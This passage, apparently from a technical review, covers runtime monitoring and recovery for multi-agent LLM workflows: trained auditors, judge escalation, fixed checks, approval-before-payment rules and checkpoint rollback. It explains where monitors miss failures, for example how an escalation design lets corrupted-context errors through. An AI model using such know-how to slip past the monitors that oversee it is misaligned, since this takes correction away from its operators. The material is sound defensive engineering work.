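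The second stage was reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. A correct "safe" verdict earned 1 and a confusion of safe with unsafe earned −1. A correct alarm earned

$$w_s \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\hat{k}-k^*)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) + w_a\, r_{\text{agent}}$$

where $\hat{k}$ is the step that the auditor named, $r_{\text{agent}}$ rewards naming the right agent, and the weights $w_s$ and $w_a$ add up to 1. An alarm that is one step off therefore still earns part of the reward.

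The researchers justify the first stage by saying that reinforcement learning alone ends in a model that calls every prefix safe, though their results are less extreme. On their main measure, Exact-F1, the untrained model scored 21.05, the first stage alone 35.63, the second alone 50.42 and both together 66.44. The first stage made the biggest difference on agentic tasks, where adding it to the second stage raised the score from 19.05 to 48.70.

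### Better mainly at staying quiet

Exact-F1 combines the share of failed runs in which the auditor names exactly the right step with the share of alarms that do so. AgentForesight-7B scored 66.44, compared with 46.56 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the general models tested. AgentForesight-7B raised false alarms on 2.4% of safe runs, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The published formula leaves out alarms on safe runs, but the scores below only make sense if those alarms count. On that basis, the published rates imply these numbers of runs:

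| Auditor | Failed runs flagged (of 163) | Right step named | Safe runs flagged (of 169) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight-7B | 125 | 97 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 142 | 88 | 73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 144 | 62 | 145 |

DeepSeek flagged more of the failures than AgentForesight-7B and named the right step almost as often. With only four false alarms, DeepSeek would have scored about 57, so false alarms account for roughly half of the gap. The general models all used the same prompt, and a stricter one might have narrowed the gap.

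The 2.4% false-alarm rate is probably optimistic, because the safe runs contained so few errors. Three of the four false alarms came from mathematics runs in which a Verifier agent briefly reached a wrong conclusion and then corrected itself. Ordinary healthy runs contain more of these self-corrected errors. Duan and colleagues found that agents resolved about half of their errors without help.

AgentForesight-7B scored 77.36 on mathematics and 78.87 on coding but only 48.70 on agentic tasks, where DeepSeek scored 41.77. Open-ended work may be harder to audit. But agentic tasks are also the ones where most failures were natural, so the auditor may partly have learned to recognise the style of the injected faults. Separate scores for injected and natural failures would help to distinguish these explanations. Until then, the agentic score is the safest guide to everyday use.

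The auditor also seemed to do well on Who&When, which was not used in its training. Its exact-step accuracy was 57.69%, compared with 38.10% for GPT-4.1. These percentages match 15 out of 26 and 16 out of 42, which suggests that each model's accuracy was calculated only over the runs it flagged. If so, AgentForesight-7B's alarms were more reliable, but it did not find more of the errors.

### Newer models on the same runs

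The general models in that comparison were GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, two versions of DeepSeek V4 and some small open models. Several were already old or were the cheaper members of their families. In October 2026, some of the same researchers published *Dream2Discern* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a broader test on the same 332 runs with an easier task. The auditor had to predict before the final step whether a run would fail, but did not have to name a step or an agent.

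| Auditor | Runs classified correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45.48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.86% |
| Grok 4.3 | 65.96% |
| Kimi K2.7-Code | 68.67% |
| AgentForesight-7B | 77.11% |
| Dream2Discern (8B) | 91.47% |

GPT-5.4 did worse than calling every run safe, which would have been right 51% of the time. The same model chose the labels for the natural failures, but it could then see the whole run and the correct answer, which evidently made a large difference.

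AgentForesight-7B's score is also lower than its original results suggest. The counts in the earlier table imply that it classified 87% of the runs correctly. The original test accepted alarms at the last step, when it may be too late to correct the run, which could explain some of the difference.

Dream2Discern is a version of Qwen3 that outputs a failure score instead of a written verdict. Its training alternates between finding a small change to the model's attention weights that worsens its predictions on a batch of prefixes and teaching the model to predict correctly despite that change. In a single-seed comparison, these perturbations raised the share of runs that the 8-billion-parameter version classified correctly from 90.06% to 91.57%, but made the 4-billion-parameter version slightly worse. Most of the advantage over the general models seems to come from ordinary training on labelled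 prefixes from the same collection.

The 8-billion-parameter version would still have to flag about 32% of successful runs to catch 95% of failures. Its score also doesn't identify a step for the harness to return to.

Neither comparison includes the newer GPT-6 models. Shen, Tang and colleagues used two of them, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, to judge completed coding runs, and each found a "first mistake" in eight of ten successful runs. Those judges had different instructions, so the result doesn't apply directly here, but it gives little reason to think that using a stronger general model will be enough to stop false alarms.

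### Calling a judge only after an alarm

Auditing every step with a language model is slow. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took almost 26 seconds per verdict, and runs in AFTraj-2K average between 11 and 12 turns. AgentForesight-7B took about one second per verdict on a high-end graphics processor, which is still thousands of times slower than a statistical monitor. One compromise is escalation, in which a fast monitor checks every step and calls a language-model judge only when it raises an alarm.

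Dubey simulated this with an assumed judge that caught 90% of failures and wrongly flagged 2% of healthy cases. Escalation then kept 82% of the detection that judging every step would provide, using 8% of the calls. Dubey later measured a real judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 161 prompts from labelled runs. It caught 54.8% of failures (95% confidence interval 44% to 65%) and wrongly flagged 5.2% of healthy cases. When the simulation used these rates, escalation still saved most of the calls but kept only 43% of the detection.

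The average combines very different results for different kinds of failure. The judge found all 21 cases in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those in which the agent's context had been corrupted. On the same runs, the echo-state monitor caught every case of corrupted context.

This is a problem for escalation because the harness acts only if both components flag the run, so it misses any failure that either one misses. The monitor would send every case of corrupted context to the judge, which would dismiss 82% of them. The judge could have recognised goal drift, but it would never see the cases the monitor missed.

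Acting when either the monitor or the judge raises an alarm would cover both kinds of failure but produce more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5% of healthy runs and their mistakes are independent, requiring both alarms would wrongly flag 0.25% of healthy runs, while accepting either would wrongly flag almost 10%. The judge would also have to go back to reading every step, so the savings would disappear. A better design might have the judge review the monitor's alarms about suspected goal drift but not let it overrule alarms about tool results.

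Gemini 2.5 Flash is a cheap model from 2025, and a newer judge would probably do better. Developers should test the judge separately on each kind of failure before giving it a veto.

Combining signals into a single score can cause a similar problem. *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (Mishra, 2026) describes CHARM, a monitor for workflows that retrieve documents and reason over them. CHARM gives a weight of 0.4 to conflict with the retrieved evidence, 0.4 to shifts in meaning between stages and 0.2 to unusual changes in confidence, and it raises an alarm at 0.55. Mishra reports that it detected 89.4% of cascades with a false positive rate of 5.3%. But with those weights, no signal can raise an alarm alone. A misread fare contradicts the evidence but barely changes the message's meaning, so CHARM might well miss it.

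### Looking up past errors

Training an auditor takes thousands of labelled runs. *CORRECT* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by giving an existing model a memory of earlier failures. GPT-5 condenses labelled failures into short schemas, each describing the signs of an error, the conditions that led to it and rules for spotting it. When a new run fails, the system finds the schemas whose embeddings are closest to the new trace's and adds them to the judge's prompt.

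On Who&When, giving GPT-5 schemas condensed from past failures doubled its exact-step accuracy, from 8.6% to 17.2% on the hand-crafted runs and from 18.3% to 38.1% on the algorithm-generated ones. Other models gained less, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 25.4% to 24.6% on the algorithm-generated runs. Condensing the failures seems to help, since Qwen2.5-7B reached 12.1% on the hand-crafted runs with schemas but only 5.2% with complete past failures in its prompt.

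Yu, Li and colleagues also report average gains of 17 to 29 points on their own set of injected errors. These figures need checking because, for three of the seven task collections, CORRECT's scores are identical to the decimal in two sets of runs that different models generated, which looks like a copying mistake.

CORRECT diagnoses runs that have already failed, so it is not yet an online auditor. It updates its memory as new labelled failures arrive, but it uses the whole trace to find similar cases. An online version would have to match a partial trace that may not yet contain evidence of the failure, and it would need to let the run continue most of the time. A prompt full of past errors could easily make a judge flag healthy runs too often. The same researchers also tested models without schemas, which recognised an injected error at the step where it occurred only 21% of the time when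 the error changed the final answer, and 17% to 18% of the time when it didn't.

### A second opinion on every answer

Another approach is to have the agents check one another. *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring* (Sakib and Das, 2026) tests this with two small models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, which answer multiple-choice questions separately, then read each other's reasoning and may revise their answers. Sakib and Das propose using the distance between the two lines of reasoning as a warning sign. However, they report no detection rates for it, and every question in the experiment goes through revision, so the results show the effect of exchanging reasoning but don't test the monitor.

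The exchange helped Phi-3 a lot on cybersecurity questions, where it had answered 23 of 58 wrongly. After reading Gemma's reasoning, it corrected 20 of those answers and spoiled one correct one. On networking questions, Gemma started with only nine wrong answers out of 98. Reading Phi-3's reasoning fixed five of them but spoiled six of the 89 correct ones, leaving Gemma slightly worse off. A third model, Llama 3.2, which chose the final answer after reading everything, did worse still on these questions, scoring 88.78% against Gemma's original 90.82%. An agent that is usually right has many more correct answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix, so it helps to have an auditor that can tell when a second opinion is worth seeking.

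## Fixed checks on tool results and required steps

A few lines of ordinary code can catch the misread fare by comparing the Searcher's message with the airline's result before the Booker acts. A check like this needs no language model, training runs or alarm threshold, but somebody has to think of it beforehand.

Dubey wrote three fixed checks to complement the statistical monitor, none of which requires knowing the right answer to the task. The first recomputes any total the agent states, using only the run's tool results. The second confirms that the agent made every tool call the task requires. The third tests whether each tool result has a form that its tool can return.

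For a single return ticket, the recomputed total is the fare in the tool result, 420. The Searcher stated 240, so the first check fails. Dubey ran this check on the agent's final answer, which in the travel workflow comes after the payment. The harness would therefore have to run it on the Searcher's message. The other two checks would pass, because the Searcher made the required call and the site returned a well-formed fare. All three would also pass if the site itself had returned a wrong price.

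A fourth check runs at each step and requires every sum of money the agent mentions to match a tool result or an arithmetic combination of several. It raised no false alarms on 25 healthy runs, but caught only about half of 11 runs in which the agent had made up an input figure. A wrong number can also match by accident. If the airline's page also lists a different flight at 240 euros, the Searcher's figure matches that price and passes the check. To prevent this, a developer has to specify which field of which tool result the number should come from.

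### Checks and monitor on the same runs

Dubey compared the checks with the statistical monitor on the same runs, at a low and a high randomness setting, and then collected 120 more runs to test the checks again:

| Runs | Failures caught by totals check | With required-calls check added | False alarms by checks | Failures caught by monitor | False alarms by monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low randomness | 60% | 96% | 0 of 63 | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |
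| High randomness | 65% | 96% | 0 of 38 | 40% | 6 of 38 (16%) |
| Later runs, checks frozen | 54% | 93% | 0 of 64 | – | – |

At low randomness, the totals check caught only slightly more failures than the monitor, but without the monitor's false alarms. The required-calls check then caught additional failures, more than a third of all those that occurred. The totals check can miss these failures because an agent that skips one of three price lookups can still add the other two correctly, so its total matches the prices it received.

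Dubey wrote the checks after inspecting failures in the low-randomness runs, so their score on those runs benefits from hindsight. The later runs are a fairer test because they used new tasks and unchanged checks. Judging by the counts, 56 of the later runs failed, and the checks together missed four of those failures. The agent had hallucinated in eight runs, four of which went undetected, and these are probably the four misses. The checks raised no false alarms in 64 healthy runs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%.

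Without changes, the checks also caught all 110 failures on Llama 3.1-8B, whereas the monitor had needed recalibration for that model. Only ten Llama runs were healthy, too few to estimate the false alarm rate reliably.

These tasks suit the checks very well because they are short and a correct run makes a known set of calls and reports a total, which is almost exactly what the checks test. The monitor had no such description of a correct run. The 96% therefore shows how well checks can work when a developer can specify success in advance. It would probably be much lower for a task like writing a market report.

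The form check was tested more broadly. It flagged 46% of the runs with planted context corruption and 44% of those with planted loops, but none with other classes of planted error and none of the 1,825 healthy runs. It flagged 218 runs in total, 215 of them within one step of the error's onset. An even simpler check, which flags a run if its last step is empty or a bare tool call, caught all seven silent aborts in Dubey's small set of unplanted failures.

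### Conditions before and after a step

A workflow that runs repeatedly can have its own checks at every step. *SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) describes a system that stores workflows for websites this way. Each step has a stated purpose, a written procedure and sometimes a program that carries it out. It also has two gates, conditions that the harness tests before and after the step.

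Their worked example creates a merge request, a proposal to combine two versions of some code, on the software platform GitLab. The first step opens the form. The gate before this step checks that the project's path is complete and that the page shows no sign-in link, since a link would mean the agent isn't logged in. The gate after it checks the page's address and looks for the heading "New merge request" and the controls for choosing the two versions. In one recorded run, the browser was still on the project's front page, so the second gate failed before any later step could act on the wrong page.

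If the first gate fails, the agent tries to repair the situation. If the program's result fails the second gate, the agent follows the written procedure instead. If that also fails, it works from the stated purpose alone. Once a quarter of the steps have failed or needed repair, the system replans the rest of the run.

The system completed 38.4% of 258 difficult web tasks with gates and 32.6% without them, a difference of about 15 tasks, but the confidence intervals overlap. The gates had a clearer effect on stored workflows. After the system repaired or updated a workflow, 3.3% of previously passing tasks failed with gates, compared with 18.6% without them. Much of the gates' value may therefore come from keeping bad repairs out of later runs.

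A gate that is too lax can let a bad step through, and one that is too strict can make the agent repeat a good step. Suppose a gate after the Booker's payment checks for a confirmation message, and the airline changes the wording. The gate fails even though the payment went through, so the agent falls back to the written procedure and the traveller pays twice. After a payment, a failed gate should stop the run instead of triggering another attempt.

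### Rules about the order of events

Some requirements concern the run's history. "No payment before approval" is an example, because the payment page looks the same whether or not the traveller has agreed. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, provide a small language for rules that the harness tests before an agent acts. One of their examples asks the user to confirm any money transfer to somebody outside the family. A version for the Booker could be:

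```
rule @confirm_fare
trigger Pay
check !traveller_approved_fare
enforce user_inspection
end
```

An attempt to pay triggers the rule. The exclamation mark means "not", so if the traveller hasn't approved the fare, the harness asks them whether to go ahead. A rule can also stop the agent, run a fixed action or make it reconsider. The developer writes `traveller_approved_fare` as an ordinary function that can read the run so far. Evaluating such conditions took between one and three milliseconds on average.

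Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order, can express the history itself. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), it has become the dominant language for specifying what agents may do. The payment rule becomes:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\forall f\,\forall a\,\bigl(\text{pay}(f,a) \rightarrow \mathbf{O}\,\text{approved}(f,a)\bigr)$$

$\mathbf{G}$ means "at every point in the run" and $\mathbf{O}$ means "now or at some earlier point". The rule allows a payment of amount $a$ for flight $f$ only if the traveller has already approved that flight at that amount. Suppose that the travel workflow includes an approval step, and that the traveller raises no objection to the misreported fare:

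| Event | Approval on record | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| The airline's site returns 420 euros for flight F | None | Holds |
| The Searcher reports 240 euros | None | Holds |
| The traveller approves F at 240 euros | F at 240 | Holds |
| The Booker tries to pay; the checkout shows 420 euros | F at 240 | Fails |

The harness blocks the payment before any money moves. A rule that required only some earlier approval would have allowed it. The harness also has to read the amount from the checkout, not from the Booker, because a Booker still using the 240 fare would report a payment that matches the approval.

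*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) tested fixed checks on an agent that responds to computer incidents. One monitor allowed a repair only if someone had approved it within the last six monitored steps and the agent had saved a checkpoint within the last three. A second monitor checked the text and destination of outgoing reports. In scripted runs with six unsafe and 28 safe requests, each monitor alone let two unsafe requests through. Together they blocked all six unsafe requests and none of the safe ones. These scripted runs show that the mechanism works, but they don't measure how often a real agent would need it.

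A further test by Ferrando shows how much such rules depend on the record. Approval for one incident was not supposed to cover a report about another, and an agent's own claim of approval didn't count as evidence. When the monitor no longer received the incident's identifier, it let through a report that had approval only for a different incident. When it didn't have access to the approvals, it blocked both legitimate reports.

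Ferrando also distinguishes between attempting an action and completing it. If the Booker tries to pay before the traveller approves and the harness blocks it, no rule-breaking payment has taken place. A monitor that marks the whole run as a violation because of that attempt would keep refusing the payment even after the traveller approves it.

Some rules about order can't work during a run. Elkoussy and Perez (2026) point out in *AgentLTL* that a requirement that something must eventually happen can't fail until the run ends. The harness can stop an unapproved payment, but it can't detect that the Writer failed to send the itinerary until the run is over.

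### Healthy runs that break the rules

Dubey's checks raised no false alarms because failing one nearly always meant the result was wrong. But an agent can break a rule about procedure and still do the task correctly.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied five general rules to recorded runs from the AgentDojo benchmark. Each rule required approval before a certain type of risky action, such as moving money or deleting something. The rules flagged 36 of 123 ordinary runs, or 29.3%. AgentDojo gives the agent one instruction and no opportunity to ask for approval, so the rules flagged every action of those types.

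More specific conditions flagged fewer ordinary runs. In the banking tasks, the general payment rule flagged 11 of 25 ordinary runs, while a version limited to transfers to payees who hadn't appeared in earlier account data flagged six. The usefulness of a check also depends on how users and agents interact. In τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, the user gave explicit permission before the agent changed anything in 52.5% of 1,980 runs, so an approval rule could have detected real approvals.

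Elkoussy and Perez tested a check similar to Dubey's check on sums of money. It required every name, file path and number in an answer to appear in some tool result. They asked agents where particular functions and classes were defined in public code repositories. With the default prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered about half of the questions correctly, and the check flagged every one of its answers, right or wrong. The researchers think large models often rely on what they remember from training. A fare given from memory should be flagged even if it is correct, because fares can change at any time, but flagging the remembered location of a well-known function may just waste time.

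### Deciding what to check

These checks can require little code. For six controlled actions, Ferrando needed 57 lines to turn tool events into the facts that the order rule uses, plus code to connect the monitor. Knowing which facts matter is harder. Many errors also leave no sign that a structural rule could detect. On R-Judge, a collection of safe and unsafe agent records, the general rules of Kekatos and colleagues flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe cases depended on meaning, such as bad advice or a leak of private information.

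In open-ended tasks, the right procedure may also change along the way. Elkoussy and Perez give the example of a branch that an agent should skip because an earlier call returned nothing. A fixed list of required calls would count that skip as a failure.

Rules about actions can still help with such tasks. An agent can write a market report in many ways, but it may have only two or three tools that spend money, send messages or delete files. A developer can write rules for those tools without predicting the rest of the run. The rules can stop the agent from sending the report to the wrong person, but they won't detect a weak argument in it.

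Language models can do some of the rule writing. In the AgentSpec experiments, Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write rules from descriptions of the risks and a few examples. The rules caught 87.26% of a coding agent's risky programs and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios; hand-written rules had prevented them in all eight. For a household robot, the paper gives 95.56% both as the rules' precision and as the share of risky cases they stopped. The second description conflicts with the reported recall of 70.96%, so it's unclear how many risky cases got through.

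Some of o1's rules protected only the files named in the examples and missed similar ones. Given a vague instruction not to pour liquids in unsafe ways, o1 banned all pouring, including watering plants. The hand-written rules were more careful, but they still lowered the robot's success rate on safe tasks from 58.62% to 54.26%. o1 is an old model, and a current one would probably write better code. But people chose and described the risks, and better coding can't fully make up for a vague description.

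With SKILL.nb, a person doesn't have to anticipate every condition, because past failures reveal some of them. Its agents turn recorded runs into reusable steps with gates, and the system tests each change, for example against earlier traces, before adopting it. A task that no agent has attempted has no recorded runs to learn from, and El Hattami and colleagues note that the benefits depend on tasks that recur, as they do at a help desk.

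## Rolling back an agent's context and workspace

Once a monitor or a fixed check flags a step, the harness can roll the run back to a checkpoint from before that step. A checkpoint needs to include the agent's context, which is everything it has read and written so far, and the state of its environment, such as the files in its workspace (the folder where it works). The harness has to save both at the same moment, because the context contains the agent's understanding of the environment, which must match the actual environment when the run resumes.

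Suppose the Searcher collects fares in a file and then runs a faulty clean-up command that deletes half of them. If the harness restores only the context, the Searcher has no record of the deletion and treats the damaged file as complete. If the harness restores only the file, the fares are back, but the context still contains whatever the Searcher concluded from their absence, perhaps that the cheap flights had sold out.

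A running program can fall out of sync with its files in the same way. Many coding agents issue commands through a background program that stays running between steps in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer. As Dong, Du and colleagues explain in *DeltaBox* (2026), restoring only the files leaves the program's memory holding contents that are no longer on disk, while restoring only its memory leaves it working with files that have since changed. A resumed agent may also choose different actions if the checkpoint leaves out details of its environment, according to *Safe to Resume?* (2026), a study of five agent frameworks.

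### How AgentRewind goes back

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, describe a system that lets an agent return to any of its own earlier decisions. It records every model call and tool call, and for each model decision it keeps a checkpoint

$$d_t = (c_t, s_t)$$

where $c_t$ is the context and $s_t$ is the state of the workspace. It stores the files with Git, the standard tool for keeping successive versions of a software project, in a separate place that the agent's own work doesn't touch.

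The agent itself decides when to go back and how far, using two extra tools. One lists up to 80 earlier checkpoints, with a summary of what the agent did and changed after each. The other takes the chosen checkpoint and a note about the abandoned attempt, such as which ideas were wrong and what to try instead.

AgentRewind then ends the current process and starts a new one. It undoes later edits to the workspace, restores deleted files and removes new ones. It rebuilds the context from the model replies and tool results in the log instead of running the model or tools again, because rerunning a command could repeat its effects. Finally, it adds the notes from all abandoned attempts and lets the model make its next decision. AgentRewind does not undo effects outside the workspace, such as a payment.

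In the travel workflow, the Searcher could go back to the point just after the airline's site returned 420 euros. It would then have to reread the result but not repeat the search.

### Continuing, restarting and rewinding

One of the researchers' test cases shows how rewinding differs from the two obvious alternatives. The agent, running on GPT-5.4 mini, had to repair the code that reads FITS image files in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, and then catalogue a set of images. Six of the files were deliberately malformed to test that the library rejects bad input, and the agent had to leave them unchanged.

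An agent that could only continue, not roll back, repaired the library but ran the catalogue generator with the wrong setting. The generator overwrote the six malformed files with valid images. The agent later made new malformed files, which the library correctly rejected, but their contents didn't match the originals.

An agent that restarted after each failure got the original files back every time, but it also lost its repairs. Over 26 restarts, it made other mistakes, such as leaving out a required entry in the list of changes.

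The agent with AgentRewind also ran the generator with the same wrong setting. It then went back to the checkpoint just before that command, with a note about what the setting had done, and ran the generator correctly.

| Strategy | Library repairs | Original malformed files | Progress on the checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Kept | Lost | 9 of 10 |
| Restart | Lost at each restart | Restored | 8 of 10 on the last attempt |
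| Rewind | Kept | Restored | 10 of 10 |

Rewinding is better than restarting here because the agent did useful work before it took the one damaging step, which no ordinary command could reverse. If the first step had been wrong, restarting would have taken little more work than rewinding.

### How much rewinding helped

The Astropy task comes from MettleBench, a collection of 82 engineering assignments that Zhuang and colleagues built for these experiments. Each has between five and 12 requirements, and the agent succeeds only if all of them hold at the end. The researchers also used Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 command-line tasks. These are the shares of tasks completed:

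| Strategy | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 mini | Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.2% | 33.7% | 78.7% |
| Restart, with a record of earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% | 70.8% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% | 83.1% |

Rewinding helped GPT-5.4 a great deal on MettleBench, but restarting alone provided more than half of the gain. With GPT-5.4 mini, the difference in success between rewinding and restarting was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the agent solved 74 tasks with rewinding, 70 without it, and 63 with restarting.

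MettleBench probably shows a larger benefit from rollback than typical work would, because the researchers admitted a task only after checking that an attempt which ignored the dependencies between its steps would fail. In one task, the agent has to remove leaked passwords from a code repository's history and also recover colleagues' lost work. If it purges the history first, it permanently destroys the lost work. Still, mistakes like this do happen in real engineering, and every task can be solved without rolling back.

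The agents also had help noticing their mistakes. Each time an agent submitted its work, a hidden evaluator checked the requirements in order and reported the first failure to the agent. AgentRewind's agent then had to choose between repairing its current work and rewinding. The experiments therefore test recovery more than detection. A Searcher that has misread a fare gets no such message, so it has no reason to rewind.

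Blocking bad actions in advance worked less well than undoing them. When a small monitor model checked every action and blocked those it classified as unsafe, GPT-5.4 completed only 34.1% of the MettleBench tasks, far fewer than with no intervention.

In a separate experiment, Zhuang and colleagues took 50 runs that had got stuck and made two copies of each, including the context and the files. They told both agents that the run had failed repeatedly and that they should try something different, but only one agent could rewind. The agents that could rewind completed 15 of the 50 tasks (30%), while those that could only continue completed four (8%). This is better evidence for rewinding than the overall scores, because both groups started from the same runs, but rewinding still didn't rescue most of them.

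### Half a rollback can be worse than none

The researchers also removed one part of AgentRewind at a time, using GPT-5.4 on MettleBench:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Complete AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the context | 65.9% |
| Never rewinding | 62.2% |
| Without the note | 51.2% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |

Restoring the context but not the files did the most harm. The agent then resumes in a workspace with changes it has no record of making, like the Searcher with the half-empty file.

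Rolling back without the note was also worse than never rolling back, probably because the model ran with its randomness setting at zero. If the harness restores the same context and files, the model receives the same input as before and will tend to make the same mistake. A run ended once five submissions in a row failed at the same requirement, so an agent repeating itself would soon run out of chances.

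Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, found a milder version of this pattern with their system, RIR. Their agents used DeepSeek-V3 to carry out simulated science experiments. A plain agent completed 67.9% of the tasks. Adding only rollback raised this slightly, to 69.4%, as did adding only lessons from the abandoned attempt, to 70.5%. Adding both raised it to 76.8%.

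### Who decides to go back, and how far

An agent that has reasoned its way into a mistake may be a poor judge of when to abandon it. *Generator-Assistant Stepwise Rollback Framework for Large Language Model Agent* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents *GA-Rollback*, a framework that gives this decision to a second model. The acting model is called the generator and the reviewing model the assistant. After each action, the assistant reads the run so far. If it finds a mistake, it identifies the earliest wrong action and explains the problem. The generator then returns to the point just before that action and tries again with the explanation.

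Three limits keep the assistant from interfering too much. The harness discards the assistant's feedback if the average probability of the words in it is below 0.93, on the theory that low probabilities show low confidence. In simulated household tasks, the assistant must wait until the generator has taken six actions, because early exploration can look like error. No task may have more than six rollbacks.

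GA-Rollback restores the environment by resetting it to the beginning and repeating every action up to the restore point, rather than loading a saved copy. That works in a simulated house, where the same actions lead to the same state and repeating them does no harm. In the travel workflow, returning to a restore point after the payment would mean paying again.

Li and colleagues tested GA-Rollback on number puzzles, household tasks and online shopping, using three small open models. Compared with an agent that simply acted, it raised average success from 21.5% to 25.7% on the puzzles, from 35.2% to 40.5% on the household tasks and from 39.2% to 48.8% on shopping. Reflexion, in which the agent reviews its first attempt and then retries the whole task, did about as well, averaging 27.6%, 39.5% and 50.1%. Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone, so rolling back during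 an attempt seems to add something to learning between attempts.

The results were much worse when Yu, Yao and colleagues tested GA-Rollback on three other models. With two of them, it scored lower on average than a plain agent that reasons between actions. With DeepSeek-V3, for example, the average fell from 62.9% to 47.7%, while RIR raised it to 69.4%. GA-Rollback rolled back about three times per science task, compared with about once for RIR. The researchers may not have tuned GA-Rollback as well as their own method, but a drop of 15 points suggests that many of its rollbacks undid sound work.

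In RIR, a reviewer decides whether to roll back, either when the agent asks to or during a periodic review of the run. These reviews happen every few steps, or sooner if the last one raised concerns. On the science tasks, RIR scored 76.8% with both triggers and 73.4% with the agent's requests alone. A version with both triggers but reviews at fixed intervals rolled back more often and scored 69.0%.

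To choose the restore point, RIR first asks a model for the stretch of the run, from step $l$ to step $u$, that probably contains the cause. Within it, the aim is to find the latest checkpoint at which the obstacle doesn't yet exist:

$$r^* = \max\{\, i \in [l,u] : \text{Escape}(C_i, f) = 1 \,\}$$

Here $C_i$ is the checkpoint at step $i$, $f$ is the reviewer's diagnosis of the failure, and Escape equals 1 if returning to $C_i$ removes the problem. Choosing the latest such checkpoint preserves as much work as possible. A language model estimates all of this from short summaries, so the quality of the restore point depends on how accurate the diagnosis is. Coding-agent experiments by Shen, Tang and colleagues give some reason for caution, since restarting at steps a judge had marked as mistakes lowered the success rate.

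### What a checkpoint costs

Saving only files is cheap, but a complete checkpoint also includes the memory of running programs, which can be large. Dong and colleagues measured several methods on coding agents:

| Method | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the files, then restart the agent and repeat its actions | – | 14.2 s |
| E2B sandbox | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
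| DeltaBox | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms |

E2B and CubeSandbox save a snapshot of a whole virtual machine. DeltaBox saves only what has changed since the last checkpoint. In the measured runs, the average step changed just about 12% of the programs' memory and 0.005% of the file data.

DeltaBox saves the files by freezing the current layer and placing an empty one on top, where all later changes go. To restore the files, it switches back to the old set of layers. To save and restore memory, it keeps a frozen copy of the running program and starts a clone from it. The clone shares the original's memory until one of them changes something, so little copying is needed at first. DeltaBox always restores the files before it resumes the program, so the program never reads the wrong version. If the frozen copy is no longer in memory, DeltaBox can rebuild the program from disk in about 9.3 milliseconds.

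DeltaBox saves each checkpoint while the agent is waiting for the model's reply, so the agent loses no time. Dong and colleagues designed it mainly for tree search, in which an agent tries many branches and repeatedly backtracks. In tree search, managing checkpoints took 39% to 51% of the running time with other methods and 1% to 2% with DeltaBox.

Correcting an occasional error is much less demanding. If each snapshot takes one second, saving one after each of 30 steps would add half a minute to a run, which is tolerable when each model call takes several seconds. Checkpoint speed is therefore unlikely to prevent rollback for a single agent. It matters more when several agents depend on one another.

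### When one agent's rollback affects another

Suppose the monitor flags the misread fare after the Booker has read the message but before it pays. If the harness rolls back only the Searcher, the Searcher reads the page again and reports 420 euros. The Booker's context still contains the old message with the fare of 240 euros, although the restored history has no record of that message. The harness therefore has to roll back the Booker too, along with any agent that has used the Booker's output.

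Researchers in distributed computing have studied this problem for decades, and K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport published a well-known method for taking snapshots of several communicating processes in 1985. The basic condition is simple. Let $r_i$ be the point to which agent $i$ returns, or the present if it doesn't go back. The restored states are consistent if, for every message $m$ from agent $i$ to agent $j$,

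$$\text{receive}_j(m) \le r_j \;\Rightarrow\; \text{send}_i(m) \le r_i$$

If an agent's restored state includes receiving a message, the sender's restored state must include sending it. It is harmless for the sender's restored state to include sending a message that the receiver has not yet read, since the harness can deliver it again. Shared files count as messages too, because an agent that reads a file receives information from whoever wrote it.

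In a one-way chain like the travel workflow, the rollback spreads only downstream. The Booker and the Writer may have to go back, but the Planner doesn't. When agents exchange messages in both directions, the rollback can spread much further. Suppose the harness saves the two agents' states separately, at different times:

| Event | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The Searcher sends a list of fares, and the Booker reads it |
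| 2 | The harness saves the Booker's state |
| 3 | The Booker asks for the price with a suitcase, and the Searcher reads the question |
| 4 | The harness saves the Searcher's state |
| 5 | The Searcher sends the new price, and the Booker reads it |
| 6 | The harness saves the Booker's state |
| 7 | The Searcher damages its file of fares |

The Searcher returns to its checkpoint at event 4. This undoes the price it sent at event 5, so the Booker can't use its checkpoint at event 6 and has to return to event 2. That undoes the question the Booker asked at event 3, but the Searcher's checkpoint at event 4 still contains the question, so the Searcher has to go back to the start. This undoes the list of fares, so the Booker has to go back to the start too. A single error at the end of the exchange has undone all of it, which is known as the domino effect.

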